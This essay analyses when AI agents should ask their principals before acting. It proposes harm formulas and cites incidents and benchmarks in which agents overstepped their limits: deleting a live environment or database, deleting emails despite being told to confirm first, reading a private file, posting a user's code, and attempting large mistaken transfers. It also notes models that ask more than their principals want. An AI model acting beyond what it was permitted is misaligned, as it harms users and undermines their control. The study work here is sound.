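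Agents can also read more into a permission than the principal meant. When Anthropic examined dangerous actions that its automated check had let through, it found that the check had usually detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. In one example, the check treated a request to "clean up the PR", a set of proposed code changes, as consent to overwrite the shared history. Inferring permission from past approvals is no safer. After interviewing 18 software practitioners and surveying 115, Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue instead of a settled preference.

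Better design can make permissions narrower. In *Options, Not Clicks*, participants granted permissions limited to a stated scope 3.5 times as often with the study's tool as with ordinary prompts. For the removals firm, permission to "confirm times I have already agreed to, and add nothing else" would cover only the routine reply, while permission to "send email to customers" would also cover the offer of free packing and the admission of fault.

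## Reversible actions that do serious harm

The reversibility-only rule also claims that no reversible action deserves a question. To test this claim, a designer has to count the harm an action does before somebody undoes it, which is easy to overlook once everything is working again. A simple measure adds it to the harm that comes afterwards:

H = λT + K + R

- H is the magnitude, the total harm if an unwanted action goes ahead.
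- λ (lambda) is the harm per hour while the action stands.
- T is the number of hours until somebody has noticed the action and undone it.
- K is the cost of undoing it, such as an engineer's time.
- R is the residue, the harm that remains afterwards. If the residue is uncertain, R is its size multiplied by its probability.

A designer who knows that an action is reversible can infer that R is probably small, but learns nothing about λ or T and very little about K.

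An agent restarts a payment service, and payments fail for twenty minutes. If failed payments cost the company $60,000 an hour, it loses $20,000, plus $500 for the time an engineer spends rolling the change back. The service returns exactly to its earlier state, but the company has still lost $20,500.

Suppose an agent pays $200,000 to the wrong supplier, who returns the money after 30 days. At 8% a year, the company loses $1,315 in interest. Staff and lawyers spend $3,000 worth of time getting the money back. There was also a 5% chance that the supplier would never return it, which adds an expected loss of $10,000.

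| | 20-minute outage | Mistaken transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Harm before it is undone (λT) | $20,000 | $1,315 |
| Cost of undoing (K) | $500 | $3,000 |
| Residue (R) | $0 | $10,000 |
| Magnitude (H) | $20,500 | $14,315 |

These amounts are invented, but they show how differently two reversible actions can do harm. Fixing the outage in ten minutes would save $10,000, while recovering the transfer in 15 days would save about $660. For the transfer, who received the money matters much more than how quickly it is recovered. If there were a 20% chance of never recovering it, the expected harm would be $44,315.

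The time of day matters too. If failed payments cost only $2,000 an hour at three in the morning, the same 20-minute outage would do about $1,170 of harm. If the agent had asked first, the principal could have told it to wait until then, saving the company more than $19,000. The restart is equally reversible at either time, so the agent can't use reversibility to choose between them. Whether the agent should ask depends on the size of the harm, how likely the principal is to object, and the burden of asking.

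### CrowdStrike, Citibank and Amazon

The most damaging real case involved CrowdStrike's security software, not an AI agent. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike released a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). About 8.5 million computers crashed.

Withdrawing the update protected computers that had not yet received it but did not repair the ones that had crashed. Adam Meyers, a senior vice president at the company, told a U.S. House of Representatives hearing (2024) that repairs were manual at first and that automated methods followed on 22 July. About 99% of the affected type of software was back online by 29 July, according to CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024). Estimating T from the time needed to withdraw the update would have given 78 minutes, but many customers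 waited hours and some waited days.

*CrowdStrike's Impact on the Fortune 500*, an analysis by the insurance firm Parametrix, put those companies' direct losses from the CrowdStrike outage at $5.4 billion, excluding Microsoft. The outage also grounded flights and interrupted critical hospital care, according to *CrowdStrike Chaos Highlights Key Cyber Vulnerabilities with Software Updates* (2024) from GAO, the US government's audit office. GAO attributed the crash to human error, and CrowdStrike says the type of update that caused it is separate from the AI in its software.

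The same update did far more harm to some companies than to others. Delta Air Lines cancelled 7,000 flights and put its losses at $500 million. CrowdStrike's lawyer replied that the company's liability should be less than $10 million and asked why other airlines had recovered much more quickly, according to Fortune (2024). A Georgia judge later allowed Delta to pursue much of its lawsuit, according to Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025). Whoever is legally to blame, T depended partly on how quickly each customer could repair its own machines, which CrowdStrike could not control.

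CrowdStrike now releases such updates to a few computers at first and then to more. This lowers λ, because a bad update harms fewer customers before somebody stops it. An agent can do the same, for example by restarting one of ten servers and checking that payments still work before it restarts the others.

A mistake at Citibank, which involved no AI, took more than two years to resolve. In August 2020 the bank meant to send about $7.8 million in interest to lenders to the cosmetics company Revlon. It instead sent them nearly $900 million of its own money, which paid off the loan about three years early. Staff noticed the next day and asked for the money back. Some lenders returned their share, but others kept about $500 million.

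In February 2021 Jesse Furman, a federal judge in New York, ruled in *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* that those lenders could keep the money. Under New York law, a creditor who is mistakenly paid money it is owed can sometimes keep it if it had no notice of the mistake. An appeals court overturned the ruling in September 2022, partly because the loan was not yet due. The payment was therefore irreversible under the trial court's ruling for almost 19 months, and nobody could have reliably labelled it reversible or irreversible on the day Citibank sent it. At the 8% used above, two years without $500 million would cost about $80 million before legal fees.

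The three people who approved the payment misunderstood which boxes in the bank's software would stop the loan's principal from going out. An extra question would therefore have helped only if it had stated the effect plainly, for instance that $900 million was about to leave the bank. The case supports the point that a recoverable payment can do serious harm, but it is weak evidence that asking first prevents such harm.

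An AI agent made the changes that led to an interruption at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, in December 2025. The two accounts of the incident differ. In the Financial Times account, as relayed in The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, change a system that customers use. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. The engineers did not need a second person's approval, which Amazon would normally have required.

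Amazon blames misconfigured access controls and says the same thing could have happened with any tool or a manual change. It says the interruption was brief and affected only Cost Explorer, a service for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions. The company says no customers contacted it about the problem. It told reporters that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that the engineer had broader permissions than expected.

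Both accounts could be largely right. Thirteen hours is a long time, but λ may have been close to zero if hardly anyone needed the service, so this is a poor example of serious harm. It better illustrates what the reversibility-only rule permits. If an agent can recreate an environment, deleting it counts as reversible, so the agent may do it without asking. Amazon responded by requiring peer review for access to live systems, whether or not a change is reversible.

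*An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes a case in which a coding agent came closer to doing lasting damage. The engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Anthropic's Claude Code to update a website. Because of a setup mistake on a new laptop, the agent treated the live system as something it could safely delete, and it erased the site and a database holding years of course data. Grigorev recovered the data with help from Amazon's support staff, but nobody knew when the agent acted that the lasting damage would be small.

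AI's role in some other outages is less clear. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) links a crash of Amazon's shopping website to inaccurate advice that an AI agent took from an old wiki. According to Nolan, Amazon says that only one of its recent incidents involved AI and that AI did not cause it. If the agent only gave advice, a rule about when it should ask before acting would not have applied.

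### Why somebody has to notice

T includes the time it takes to notice the mistake as well as the time it takes to repair it. Customers complain about failed payments within minutes, but other mistakes take longer to notice. Suppose an agent changes a discount setting on a Friday evening, and the shop undercharges its customers by $500 an hour. The owner notices 60 hours later and corrects the setting in a minute. The mistake has cost $30,000, more than the payment outage, although it did less than a hundredth as much harm per hour.

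If the agent had reported the change immediately, the owner might have corrected it within an hour, at a cost of $500. A defender of the rule could therefore propose that agents take reversible actions without asking but always report them. This is much better than acting silently, provided that agents report what the principal needs to know.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, tested a similar case. A user asked an agent to act on a record, for example to cancel Sophia Silva's flight reservation, when two reservations were in that name. By the researchers' standard, an agent that can't tell which one the user means should ask, or tell the user about the doubt while the action can still be undone.

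In most of the tests, the tool's description told the agent that the action was permanent. For 13 models, the researchers repeated some tests with a description saying that the action could be undone at any time, and they added a tool for restoring the record. Models that had previously held back now acted more often:

- In one test, the user first named a reservation that was easy to identify and then asked about Sophia Silva's. Four models acted more often than before, by 21 to 44 percentage points.
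- In another, the search returned only the first match, and the tool's description mentioned this limit. Three models acted more often, by 29 to 38 points.

In a third test, the search results listed one reservation but gave the total as two. Twelve models acted, and 11 of them told the user about the other reservation in at most half of the runs in which they acted. The models had a tool to undo the mistake, but users often had no reason to look for one, and it wouldn't be much use to a passenger who discovered the wrong cancellation at the airport.

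These results don't show that the restore tool made the models less open. Some may disclose just as little after a permanent action, although one model mentioned the other reservation in 63% of the runs in which it had permanently cancelled one. The scoring was also rough, because a program searched the final message for both record numbers or for words such as "two" and "another". Three models newer than these 13, including Claude Opus 5.5, never took a permanent action when the search reported a second record, but the researchers did not test them with reversible actions.

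An agent sometimes harms someone other than the person it is talking to. In a simulated shop, Zhao and colleagues added a second customer with the same name and postcode as the one making the request. When the lookup tool returned the second customer first, the agents changed that customer's account in about a quarter of conversations, mostly without questioning whether it was the right one. The researchers created this coincidence deliberately, so the figure isn't an estimate of how often it happens. But a customer whose order disappears this way would not see the agent's report, and might notice only when a parcel failed to arrive.

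Public descriptions of agents cover recording actions much more than repairing them. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 research papers, technical documents and other public sources, and found clear descriptions of monitoring records in 37 and of recovery in only two. Shi and DiFranzo chose the sources by hand, and a developer may have recovery procedures that it hasn't published. Still, a principal who relies on undoing an agent's actions should check that somebody has worked out how to do it.

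### Was the outage ever reversible?

A defender of the rule can reply that the outage was not reversible. An engineer can restore the payment service but can't give back the 20 minutes or recover the sales the company lost when customers gave up. On this view, the rule was sound and the agent misapplied it.

The reply has some support, because people disagree about what must be restored for an action to count as reversed. Customers whose payments failed have arguably acted on the changed state, which would rule out restoration under Waghmare and Sufi's conditions. Zhai and colleagues, however, don't count lost time as something that must be restored.

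If reversibility depends only on the server's state, the restart is reversible, because the server ends up with the same settings and data as before. The agent therefore restarts it without asking, and the company loses $20,500.

If every consequence counts, the agent asks before the restart, but also before almost everything else. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008) that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs in only one direction. An agent that reformats a private draft and changes it back a minute later has still used up a minute and a little electricity. It would then be true that no reversible action requires asking first, but only because hardly any action would be reversible.

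Sunstein suggests two narrower meanings of irreversibility. An action may be irreversible because it closes off choices that people could want later, or because it destroys something distinctive that money can't replace, such as a species. These meanings make the idea useful again, but neither covers an ordinary outage. Once the payment service is running, the company has lost money but has roughly the same choices as before, and the principal still wanted to be asked first.

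A more promising position is that an action is irreversible only if it leaves significant residue, where residue includes lost time and lost sales. The table compares this with the two earlier readings.

| What has to be put back | Reformat a private draft | Confirm a meeting | Restart the payment service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the state | Act | Ask | Act |
| Every consequence | Ask | Ask | Ask |
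| Everything except insignificant residue | Act | Act | Ask |
| What the principal wants | Act | Act | Ask |

The middle position gives the right answer in all three cases, but it does so by measuring harm. If a payment service and an unused test server are each down for 20 minutes, a designer has to consider the harm per minute, λ, to decide that only the first outage is significant.

Repair costs raise the same problem. Suppose an agent changes a security setting on 2,000 laptops, and a technician needs 15 minutes to change each one back. At $60 an hour, the repairs cost $30,000, even though every laptop ends up as it was. The agent makes the change without asking unless the technician's wages count as residue. If they do, the residue includes the harm done in the meantime, the cost of repair and whatever remains afterwards, which together make up H.

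The defender could avoid making the agent estimate any of this by having a company list in advance what counts as irreversible, such as any interruption to payments. The agent would then only have to check the list. Waghmare and Sufi's classes already treat service availability in much this way, and such a list keeps much of the rule's simplicity. But whoever writes the list has to judge harm to decide that the payment service belongs on it and the test server doesn't. The agent would also have to ask before a restart at three in the morning, when it might do little harm, unless the list took the time of day into account.

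## Whether the principal would object

Even an exact measure of harm would get some cases wrong, because principals also care about what they have permitted. Suppose a principal asks an agent to check tomorrow's calendar for conflicts and list them. The agent finds two overlapping meetings and moves one to three o'clock. The principal can move it back in seconds but may well be annoyed, having asked only for a list. Or suppose a company orders its agent to wipe 400 old laptops before selling them. Wiping destroys every file for good, and a mistake could do serious harm. But the company named both the machines and the action, so asking first would only make it repeat itself.

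Under the reversibility-only rule, the agent moves the meeting without asking and asks before wiping the laptops. Adding the size of the harm to the rule corrects neither mistake, since a moved meeting does little harm and an unwanted wipe does a lot. *Same Action, Different Justification* isolates the missing factor with pairs of test cases. In each pair, the agent takes exactly the same irreversible action, with the same tool, target and settings, but only one of the two users asked for it, so a check based only on the action has to treat both cases alike.

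### Permission, objection and harm

It helps to keep three questions apart:

- *Did the principal authorise the action?* This depends on what the principal has said or done so far.
- *Would the principal say no if the agent asked?* This depends on what the principal wants now, which the agent may not know. The chance of a no is the objection probability.
- *Would the action harm the principal or anyone else?* This depends on what happens afterwards.

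The answers often differ.

| Action | Authorised? | Would the principal say no? | Harmful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiping the 400 laptops as ordered | Yes | No | No |
| Moving a meeting, when asked only to list conflicts, to a time the principal would have chosen | No | No | No |
| Buying printer paper under a standing order, a week before the office closes | Yes | Yes | Slightly |
| Reading a private file while looking for a sales figure | No | Yes | Perhaps not |
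| Posting fake bad reviews of a competitor, as ordered | Yes | No | Yes, to the competitor |

Permission can go out of date, as it does with the printer paper. The principal set up the order months before anyone planned to close the office. An agent that checks only whether it has permission would still buy the paper, even if it had read the email about the closure earlier that day.

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a test run similar to the private file case. A user asked an agent to find this quarter's target figure in its workspace, the folder it was meant to use. The agent, running on Gemini 3.8 Flash, searched the user's home directory outside that folder and read a private finance file. Reading a file changes nothing, so it falls in Waghmare and Sufi's lowest class, R0, and a gate based on reversibility would never stop it.

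The probability that the principal would object helps an agent decide whether to ask, but it does not protect other people from harm the principal accepts. Asking about the fake reviews does nothing for the competitor, because the principal will say yes. Asking might not have stopped the 12,400 unlawful debt notices in Serdar and Mertayak's test either, since officials who had chosen the method might well have approved them. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 695 reported incidents involving deployed agents and describes cases in which the harm reached people who had never used the agent. Asking could prevent such harm when it is accidental, since the principal may object to it too, but if the principal wants the harm or doesn't mind it, the agent needs some other limit, such as refusing or going to someone else with authority.

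People disagree about actions that the principal did not authorise but would have approved. Zhang and colleagues imagine a user, Emily, who asks an agent to suggest which emails she could archive or delete. The agent makes suggestions but also archives several threads and deletes a few promotional emails. Emily checks and finds she has lost nothing important. Zhang and colleagues argue that the agent has still failed her, because she has less control than she thought, trusts it less, and may be held responsible for what it does.

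However, people value assistants who take sensible steps without being told, and an agent that never does so creates more work. Emily might have agreed to every deletion and still wanted the agent to ask. If so, she was unlikely to object to the deletions themselves, and the damage is her lost trust, which a designer can count as part of the harm. That damage may be small after one lucky guess, but an agent that guesses right about ten promotional emails may guess wrong about the eleventh email, and Emily can't rely on limits that the agent ignores whenever it is confident. This is a good reason to ask before deleting mail, but a weaker reason to ask before a step such as correcting a misspelt word in a draft the agent is already editing.

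### What an agent can go on

An agent can't observe whether its principal would object, so it has to estimate this from the instruction, earlier answers, and what people in the principal's position usually want.

A similar problem arises with human agents in American law. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, summarised the rules in its Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006). Under section 2.02, an agent has authority to do what the principal's words or conduct specify or imply, and anything necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives. This authority depends on how the agent reasonably understands those words and objectives when deciding how to act. If the agent knows what the principal means, that meaning applies. Otherwise the test is what a reasonable person in the agent's position would understand, given the circumstances the agent knows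 or should know about.

This standard handles several of the earlier cases well:

- A request to list conflicts does not imply permission to move a meeting, and nobody has to move a meeting to list it. Opening the calendar entries to see which ones overlap is necessary, so the agent needs no further permission for that.
- The order to wipe the laptops specifies the action, so the agent has authority however permanent the result.
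- An agent that has read about the office closure can no longer reasonably think that its principal wants more paper, even though nobody has cancelled the order.

The standard doesn't mention reversibility or settle whether the agent should ask. Suppose a principal says "book the usual hotel" and has stayed at the same one on nine of the last ten trips. An agent that books it has interpreted the instruction reasonably and has authority. There may still be a 10% chance that the principal wanted the other hotel this time. That hardly matters if the booking is free to cancel, but it may be worth asking if the room costs $3,000 and is nonrefundable. Section 2.02 determines only whether the agent has authority, but to decide whether to ask, the agent also needs to estimate how likely the principal is to object.

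The comparison is also only an analogy. The Restatement's definition of agency, which Zhang and colleagues quote, requires both sides to consent. A human agent who oversteps may have to pay for the loss, and so has a reason to ask first that an AI agent lacks.

Earlier answers are useful because an agent can count them. If a principal has refused k of n similar requests, a standard formula called Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of a refusal next time:

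(k + 1) / (n + 2)

With no history, the estimated probability that the principal would object is one half. After 20 approvals and no refusals, it falls to 1/22, or about 4.5%. If the principal refused two of the 20 requests, it is 3/22, or about 14%.

The formula assumes that the requests are alike and that the principal thought about each answer, so the estimate can be too low if the principal approves requests out of habit. Deciding which requests are alike is even harder. Twenty approved replies to colleagues are weak evidence that the principal would approve a reply to a customer who is threatening to sue. Once the agent stops asking, it learns only from complaints, and a principal won't complain about an action they haven't noticed. The agent could keep its estimate current by occasionally asking about a routine case.

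An approval also covers only what the agent asked. When agents in Pochampally's tests stopped with a question, the researchers replied with a fixed approval. Of 227 questions, 120 asked only for permission, and the agent acted after 97.5% of them. The other 107 offered alternatives, asked about timing, or combined a request for permission with a request for information. After a question about timing, the agent acted only a third of the time. If an agent asks "Shall I send it now or tomorrow?" and records the "yes" as approval to send, it may be recording an approval the principal didn't mean to give.

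Without a history, the agent can fall back on what most people would want, but people differ. In *PersonaCUABench*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave agents 74 browser tasks and had a language model play users of different ages, incomes and levels of expertise, each asking for the same task in their own words. In one task, an older user wanted to confirm a fixed price before the agent sent a freelancer an offer. The agent stopped before sending it. The automatic checker marked the task as failed, but the simulated user rated the result five out of five.

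The agents were not good at finding out what a particular user wanted. Only 24% of their 609 questions were about a requirement that the user had left out. With GPT-6 Astra, the agent completed less of the task than it had with the original instructions, even when it was shown the user's profile or made to ask a question. The users were simulated, and most of the requirements had nothing to do with permission, so the results are better evidence of how much people's wishes vary than of how often they would object.

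### Orders the principal may not mean

An explicit order usually makes an objection unlikely, but some orders contain mistakes. Suppose a company pays a supplier $5,000 every month, and one month the order is for $5,000,000. If one order in 100,000 is a genuine payment of that size and ten in 100,000 have three extra zeros, there is about a 91% chance that the order is a mistake and the principal would object to the payment. If the company were buying a building that week, a genuine payment would be far more likely, and the agent might not need to ask about the amount.

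Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAbstain*, tested how well 17 models recognise reasons to stop. They built 263 pairs of tasks. The two tasks in each pair differed in one detail, so that the agent should do one but refuse or ask for clarification on the other. In one group of pairs, the stakes were high and the agent could see the reason to stop before it acted. The models handled both tasks correctly in 7% to 53% of these pairs.

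Three models tried to make a $5,000,000 bank transfer, and one of them entered the recipient as "IRS Tax Department". The transfers failed only because the simulated account held too little money. None of the 17 models is among today's leading models, and newer ones may be more careful. Still, these attempts show why an agent should not treat an explicit instruction as proof that its principal would agree.

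The models were not noticeably more cautious when a task would change something. They correctly held back on 58.5% of tasks that involved an action such as sending an email or deleting a file, and on 61.8% of tasks that only asked for information. Seven models also cancelled a flight before noticing that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. The user had asked for the cancellation only as part of changing flights. An agent that considers each step separately would find clear permission for the cancellation and miss the condition attached to it.

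### How models and people respond to a narrower request

Pochampally's DelegationBench gives the most direct evidence on whether models distinguish permission from harm and reversibility. It contains 156 short scenarios, each with an instruction, some context and a proposed action. Ten models judged every scenario five times, choosing whether to act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact, or refuse. Three computer-science students judged the same scenarios.

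The main test used 48 matched pairs of scenarios, 12 for each of four features. The scenarios in each pair were meant to differ in only one feature, so a change in the decision would show that the feature mattered. The table gives the range across the ten models and the change in how often a majority of annotators chose to act.

| What changed within the pair | Change in how often models acted | Change in how often most annotators chose to act |
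|---|---|---|
| Scope: the user no longer asked for the action | 78 to 100 points lower | 8 points lower |
| Stakes: a mistake would cost more | 0 to 65 points lower | 10 points lower |
| Reversibility: nobody could undo the action | 17 to 63 points lower | 10 points lower |
| Visibility: other people would see the result | 17 points lower to 2 points higher | No change |

The models responded to scope far more than to anything else, but the annotators did not. When the user had asked for the action, 29 of the annotators' 36 votes were to act, compared with 19 when the user had asked for something narrower. In eight of the 12 narrower versions, most annotators would have gone ahead. In the calendar example, which was one of those eight, every model stopped moving the meeting when the user asked only about conflicts, but most annotators would still have moved it.

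The calendar example is therefore less clear-cut than it looks. Some principals would be annoyed, while others would be glad to have one less thing to do. The annotators also differed widely. Narrowing the request lowered one annotator's rate of acting by 8 points and another's by 58. Three technically trained students can't represent principals in general, but their disagreement supports treating objection as a probability that depends on the person. It also suggests that models that treat the wording of a request as a strict limit will sometimes ask when their principal would rather they didn't.

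The annotators judged whether the agent should act or ask. A person can want to be asked about something they would then approve, so the votes don't directly measure how likely the principal is to object.

The results for stakes and reversibility are harder to interpret. A later check found that 13 of the 24 pairs for these two features also changed something else, such as whether the task could succeed. Without those pairs, the drop in how often GPT-5.6 Sol acted when the stakes were raised shrank from 42 points to 12, while the drop grew from 47 to 76 for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 65 to 100 for Claude Opus 4.8. The annotators' small response to stakes also means little, because they would have acted in only 10% of the low-stakes versions and so had almost no room to become more cautious. These figures therefore can't establish whether reversibility or the size of the harm matters more. The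 result for scope is more reliable, because those pairs kept the context and action identical and changed only the request.

A system can score well overall on such a test and still fail to notice permission. Pochampally wrote a simple rule that looked for certain words, such as those that suggest risk. It agreed with the annotators on 69.1% of the scenarios, more often than eight of the ten models did. Yet its decision changed in only nine of the 48 pairs, and in only three of the 12 where the user's request changed.

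The models' judgements also depended on how the question was worded. Presenting the same choice in a different format changed how often GPT-OSS-20B chose to act by as much as 52.5 percentage points, although the rate for Claude Opus 4.8 changed by only 4.2 points. A designer who wants a model to estimate whether the principal would object should check that the estimate stays about the same when the question is reworded.

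The models asked less often when acting with tools than when judging a proposed action, but the size of the drop also varied. GPT-5.6 Sol asked in 19.2% of cases when judging and 15.8% when acting, while Gemini 3.6 Flash fell from 40.0% to 6.7%. The models could always ask, but the version with tools did not show them the proposed action or mention permission, and either difference might explain the drop. Seeing an action written out may prompt a model to consider whether the user wanted it, in which case an agent might do better if it had to state each action before taking it. The study did not test this on the same ambiguous tasks.

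The models did much better when a written rule settled the matter. One rule, for example, let the agent reschedule a meeting if every attendee was an employee, unless the meeting was in a protected time slot. Three of the models followed rules like this with 97.3% to 100% accuracy, averaged over cases where they should act and cases where they should ask. They also decided correctly at all 17 points taken from simulated shop tasks, where the rules required the customer's confirmation before any important change. When a rule is clear, the agent doesn't have to estimate whether its principal would object, so most of the difficulty lies in cases that no written rule covers.

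### How often agents overstep

Zhang and colleagues measured what agents do when an ordinary request sets the limits. They collected 44 real cases in which an agent went beyond its instructions and developed them into 286 tasks, which they call AuthorizationBench. Each task has an instruction, conditions for completing it, and a list of actions that the instruction does not permit. In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent solves the problem but also posts some of the user's sensitive code on the forum from the user's account.

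Agents took at least one forbidden action in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across 24 combinations of model, settings and surrounding software. It may be lower in everyday tasks, because the researchers built the test tasks from cases that had gone wrong and added pressures that might lead an agent to overstep. But they counted only the forbidden actions on their list, so they may have missed others.

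In 91 pairs of tasks, the forbidden action directly harmed someone's safety or privacy in one version but not in the other. Agents took the forbidden action in 17.9% of runs when it was harmful and in 20.8% when it was not, a difference that could be due to chance. A test that checks only for harm would have missed more than a third of the oversteps in the benchmark. Giving the models more time to reason made almost no difference overall.

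Agents overstepped in 14.0% of runs where they asked the user something before finishing, compared with 21.6% of runs where they didn't. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for the model, the software and the type of task. It doesn't prove that asking prevented oversteps, because agents may ask more often in runs where they are already being careful.

The simulated user in these tests always refused when the agent proposed a forbidden action, meaning anything outside the instruction. DelegationBench's annotators would have accepted many such actions, so some real principals would not have minded some of the oversteps that Zhang and colleagues counted. The 19.2% figure measures broken limits, so the share of unwelcome actions could be lower.

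Summer Yue had made clear what she wanted. In February 2026 Yue, who directs research on AI alignment and safety at Meta, connected an agent called OpenClaw to her email. She asked it to suggest what to delete or archive, according to ForkLog's *OpenClaw AI Agent Runs Amok, Deletes Meta Researcher's Emails*, and told it to "confirm before acting". It began deleting her messages anyway. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer (Ahmed 2026, *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*). Accounts differ on how much it deleted. A speaker at an industry conference said Yue had lost the entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* entry says the agent "attempted" to delete emails.

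Yue was virtually certain to object, and the agent didn't have to infer this. Yet if the messages went to a bin from which Yue could restore them, a rule based only on reversibility would have let the agent delete them all without asking.

The case also suggests that written rules may be less reliable in long sessions than in DelegationBench's short tests, where the models always had the rule in front of them. Yue had given her agent an explicit rule that worked on a small practice inbox, but her real inbox was much larger. When a session grows too long for a model to hold, the software compresses the earlier part. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports this as a possible cause of the failure. If that is what happened, the compression may have removed the instruction to ask. A setting in the email program that let the agent read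 and label messages but not delete them would have worked even if the model no longer had Yue's instruction.

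## Comparing the expected harm with the cost of asking

An agent may know roughly how much harm an unwanted action would do and how likely its principal is to object, and still not know whether a question is worth the trouble. That also depends on how much the question costs and whether the principal would catch the mistake. A simple rule uses four quantities:

- p is the objection probability, here the chance that a principal who fully understood the action would say no.
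- q is the chance that a question catches the mistake.
- H is the magnitude of the harm.
- c is the cost of asking, in attention and delay.

If the agent acts without asking, the expected harm is p × H. If it asks, it pays c, and some mistakes still get through, because a principal who reads carelessly may approve an action they don't want. The expected total is then c + p × (1 − q) × H. Asking is cheaper when

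p × q × H > c

In the earlier payment service example, a badly timed restart caused an estimated $20,500 in harm. If there is a 10% chance that the principal would object, acting without asking has an expected cost of $2,050. If asking costs $5 and prevents four in five mistakes, its total expected cost is $415, which saves $1,635.

Reversibility affects the decision through H, because an action that nobody can undo tends to leave more lasting harm. It has no separate term in the inequality.

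### Six cases

The table applies the inequality to six actions, with q = 0.8 and c = $5. The probabilities and most of the amounts are invented.

| Action | p | H | p × q × H | Inequality | Reversibility-only rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending a routine reply | 2% | $20 | $0.32 | Act | Ask |
| Deleting a rebuildable cache | 1% | $15 | $0.12 | Act | Ask |
| Renaming a draft | 5% | $1 | $0.04 | Act | Act |
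| Mailing 50,000 customers | 5% | $30,000 | $1,200 | Ask | Ask |
| Restarting the payment service | 10% | $20,500 | $1,640 | Ask | Act |
| Transferring $200,000 | 3% | $14,315 | $344 | Ask | Act |

The reversibility-only rule gets four of the six cases wrong. The cases were chosen to expose its failures, so this count doesn't estimate how often it fails in practice. The rule would also get the bank transfer case right if a designer classed bank transfers as irreversible.

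The two needless questions waste less than $10 in total, while failing to ask the two needed ones costs about $1,970. That comparison can reverse depending on how often each action comes up. An agent that sends 50 replies on each of 250 working days would waste about $58,500 a year by asking before each one, while an agent that does a restart once a month without asking would lose about $19,600 a year.

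Rearranging the inequality gives a break-even objection probability, c / (q × H), above which the agent should ask. It is about 31% for the reply and 0.03% for the restart. The draft has no such probability, because asking costs $5 and could prevent only $1 of harm.

With these figures, the agent can use a much less precise estimate of p. For the restart, it only has to judge whether the chance of an objection is above about one in 3,300. If it used Laplace's rule of succession, it would stop asking about routine replies after two approvals in a row, but it would keep asking about restarts until it had nearly 3,300.

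Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *CASEL*, compared rules of this kind on a larger scale by simulating tasks of 20 actions each. Using the same amount of computation for each rule, they gave extra scrutiny to the actions with the highest chance of failure, the greatest potential harm, or the highest product of the two. Seriously harmful failures occurred in 14.75% of tasks when they ranked actions by chance of failure alone, 5.82% when they used the product, and 4.38% when they used potential harm alone. But the product gave the lowest average harm per task, at 0.120 on the researchers' scale, compared with 0.136 for potential harm and 0.184 for chance of failure.

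Part of the improvement may come from sending more actions to a person, since the product ranking sent 12.6% of them and the chance-of-failure ranking sent 6.9%. The simulation also optimistically assumed that a person's approval removes 96% of failures.

In the simulation, reversibility instead determined which safeguards were available. For example, an agent could rehearse a reversible change in an isolated environment, but not an irreversible commitment. The researchers' own policy, which also weighed the burden of each safeguard, had serious failures in 7.02% of tasks. That rate rose to 15.53% when they removed every safeguard except automated checks.

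### Horvitz's thresholds

The same comparison predates today's agents. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Microsoft researcher Eric Horvitz described LookOut, a program that read incoming email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. It could do nothing, ask the user, or open the calendar with the details filled in. Horvitz assigned each option one value if the user wanted to schedule a meeting and another if they didn't, and the program chose the option with the highest expected value. This produces two probability thresholds, one between doing nothing and asking, and one between asking and acting.

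The upper threshold is the inequality in another form. If the principal wants the action, asking first is worse than acting by c. If the principal doesn't want it, asking first is better by qH − c. The two options break even when

(1 − p) × c = p × (qH − c)

which simplifies to p = c / (qH). Horvitz measured the chance that the user wants the action, so the restart's 0.03% becomes a requirement to be at least 99.97% sure before acting.

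The lower threshold adds something that p × q × H > c leaves out, because the inequality compares asking only with acting. An agent can also drop the idea. Let B be the benefit of an action the principal wants. Asking is better than doing nothing when

(1 − p) × B − p × (1 − q) × H > c

If a restart is worth $1,000 to a principal who wants it, the agent should restart the server without asking when p is below 0.03%, and ask first when p is between 0.03% and about 19.5%. When p is higher, the agent should leave the server alone without asking, because the principal might approve the restart by mistake.

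Horvitz also treated the user's attention as changing from moment to moment. LookOut waited before offering help, and waited longer after a long message because people needed time to read it. Users could set the two thresholds themselves without assigning a value to anything. A wrong guess by LookOut opened an unwanted calendar window, so its record is weak evidence of how well people would set thresholds for actions that can cost $20,000.

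### Wrong refusals and harm to others

A principal can also say no to an action they would have wanted. If w is the chance of a wrong refusal, the condition for asking becomes

p × q × H > c + (1 − p) × w × B

Yan (2026) measured both kinds of mistake in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* In one group, 34 people approved or denied each of 18 actions in a simulated day. They blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the assigned task and allowed 94.1% of the actions the task required. These rates suggest a q of about 0.6, below the 0.8 in the table, and a w of about 6%.

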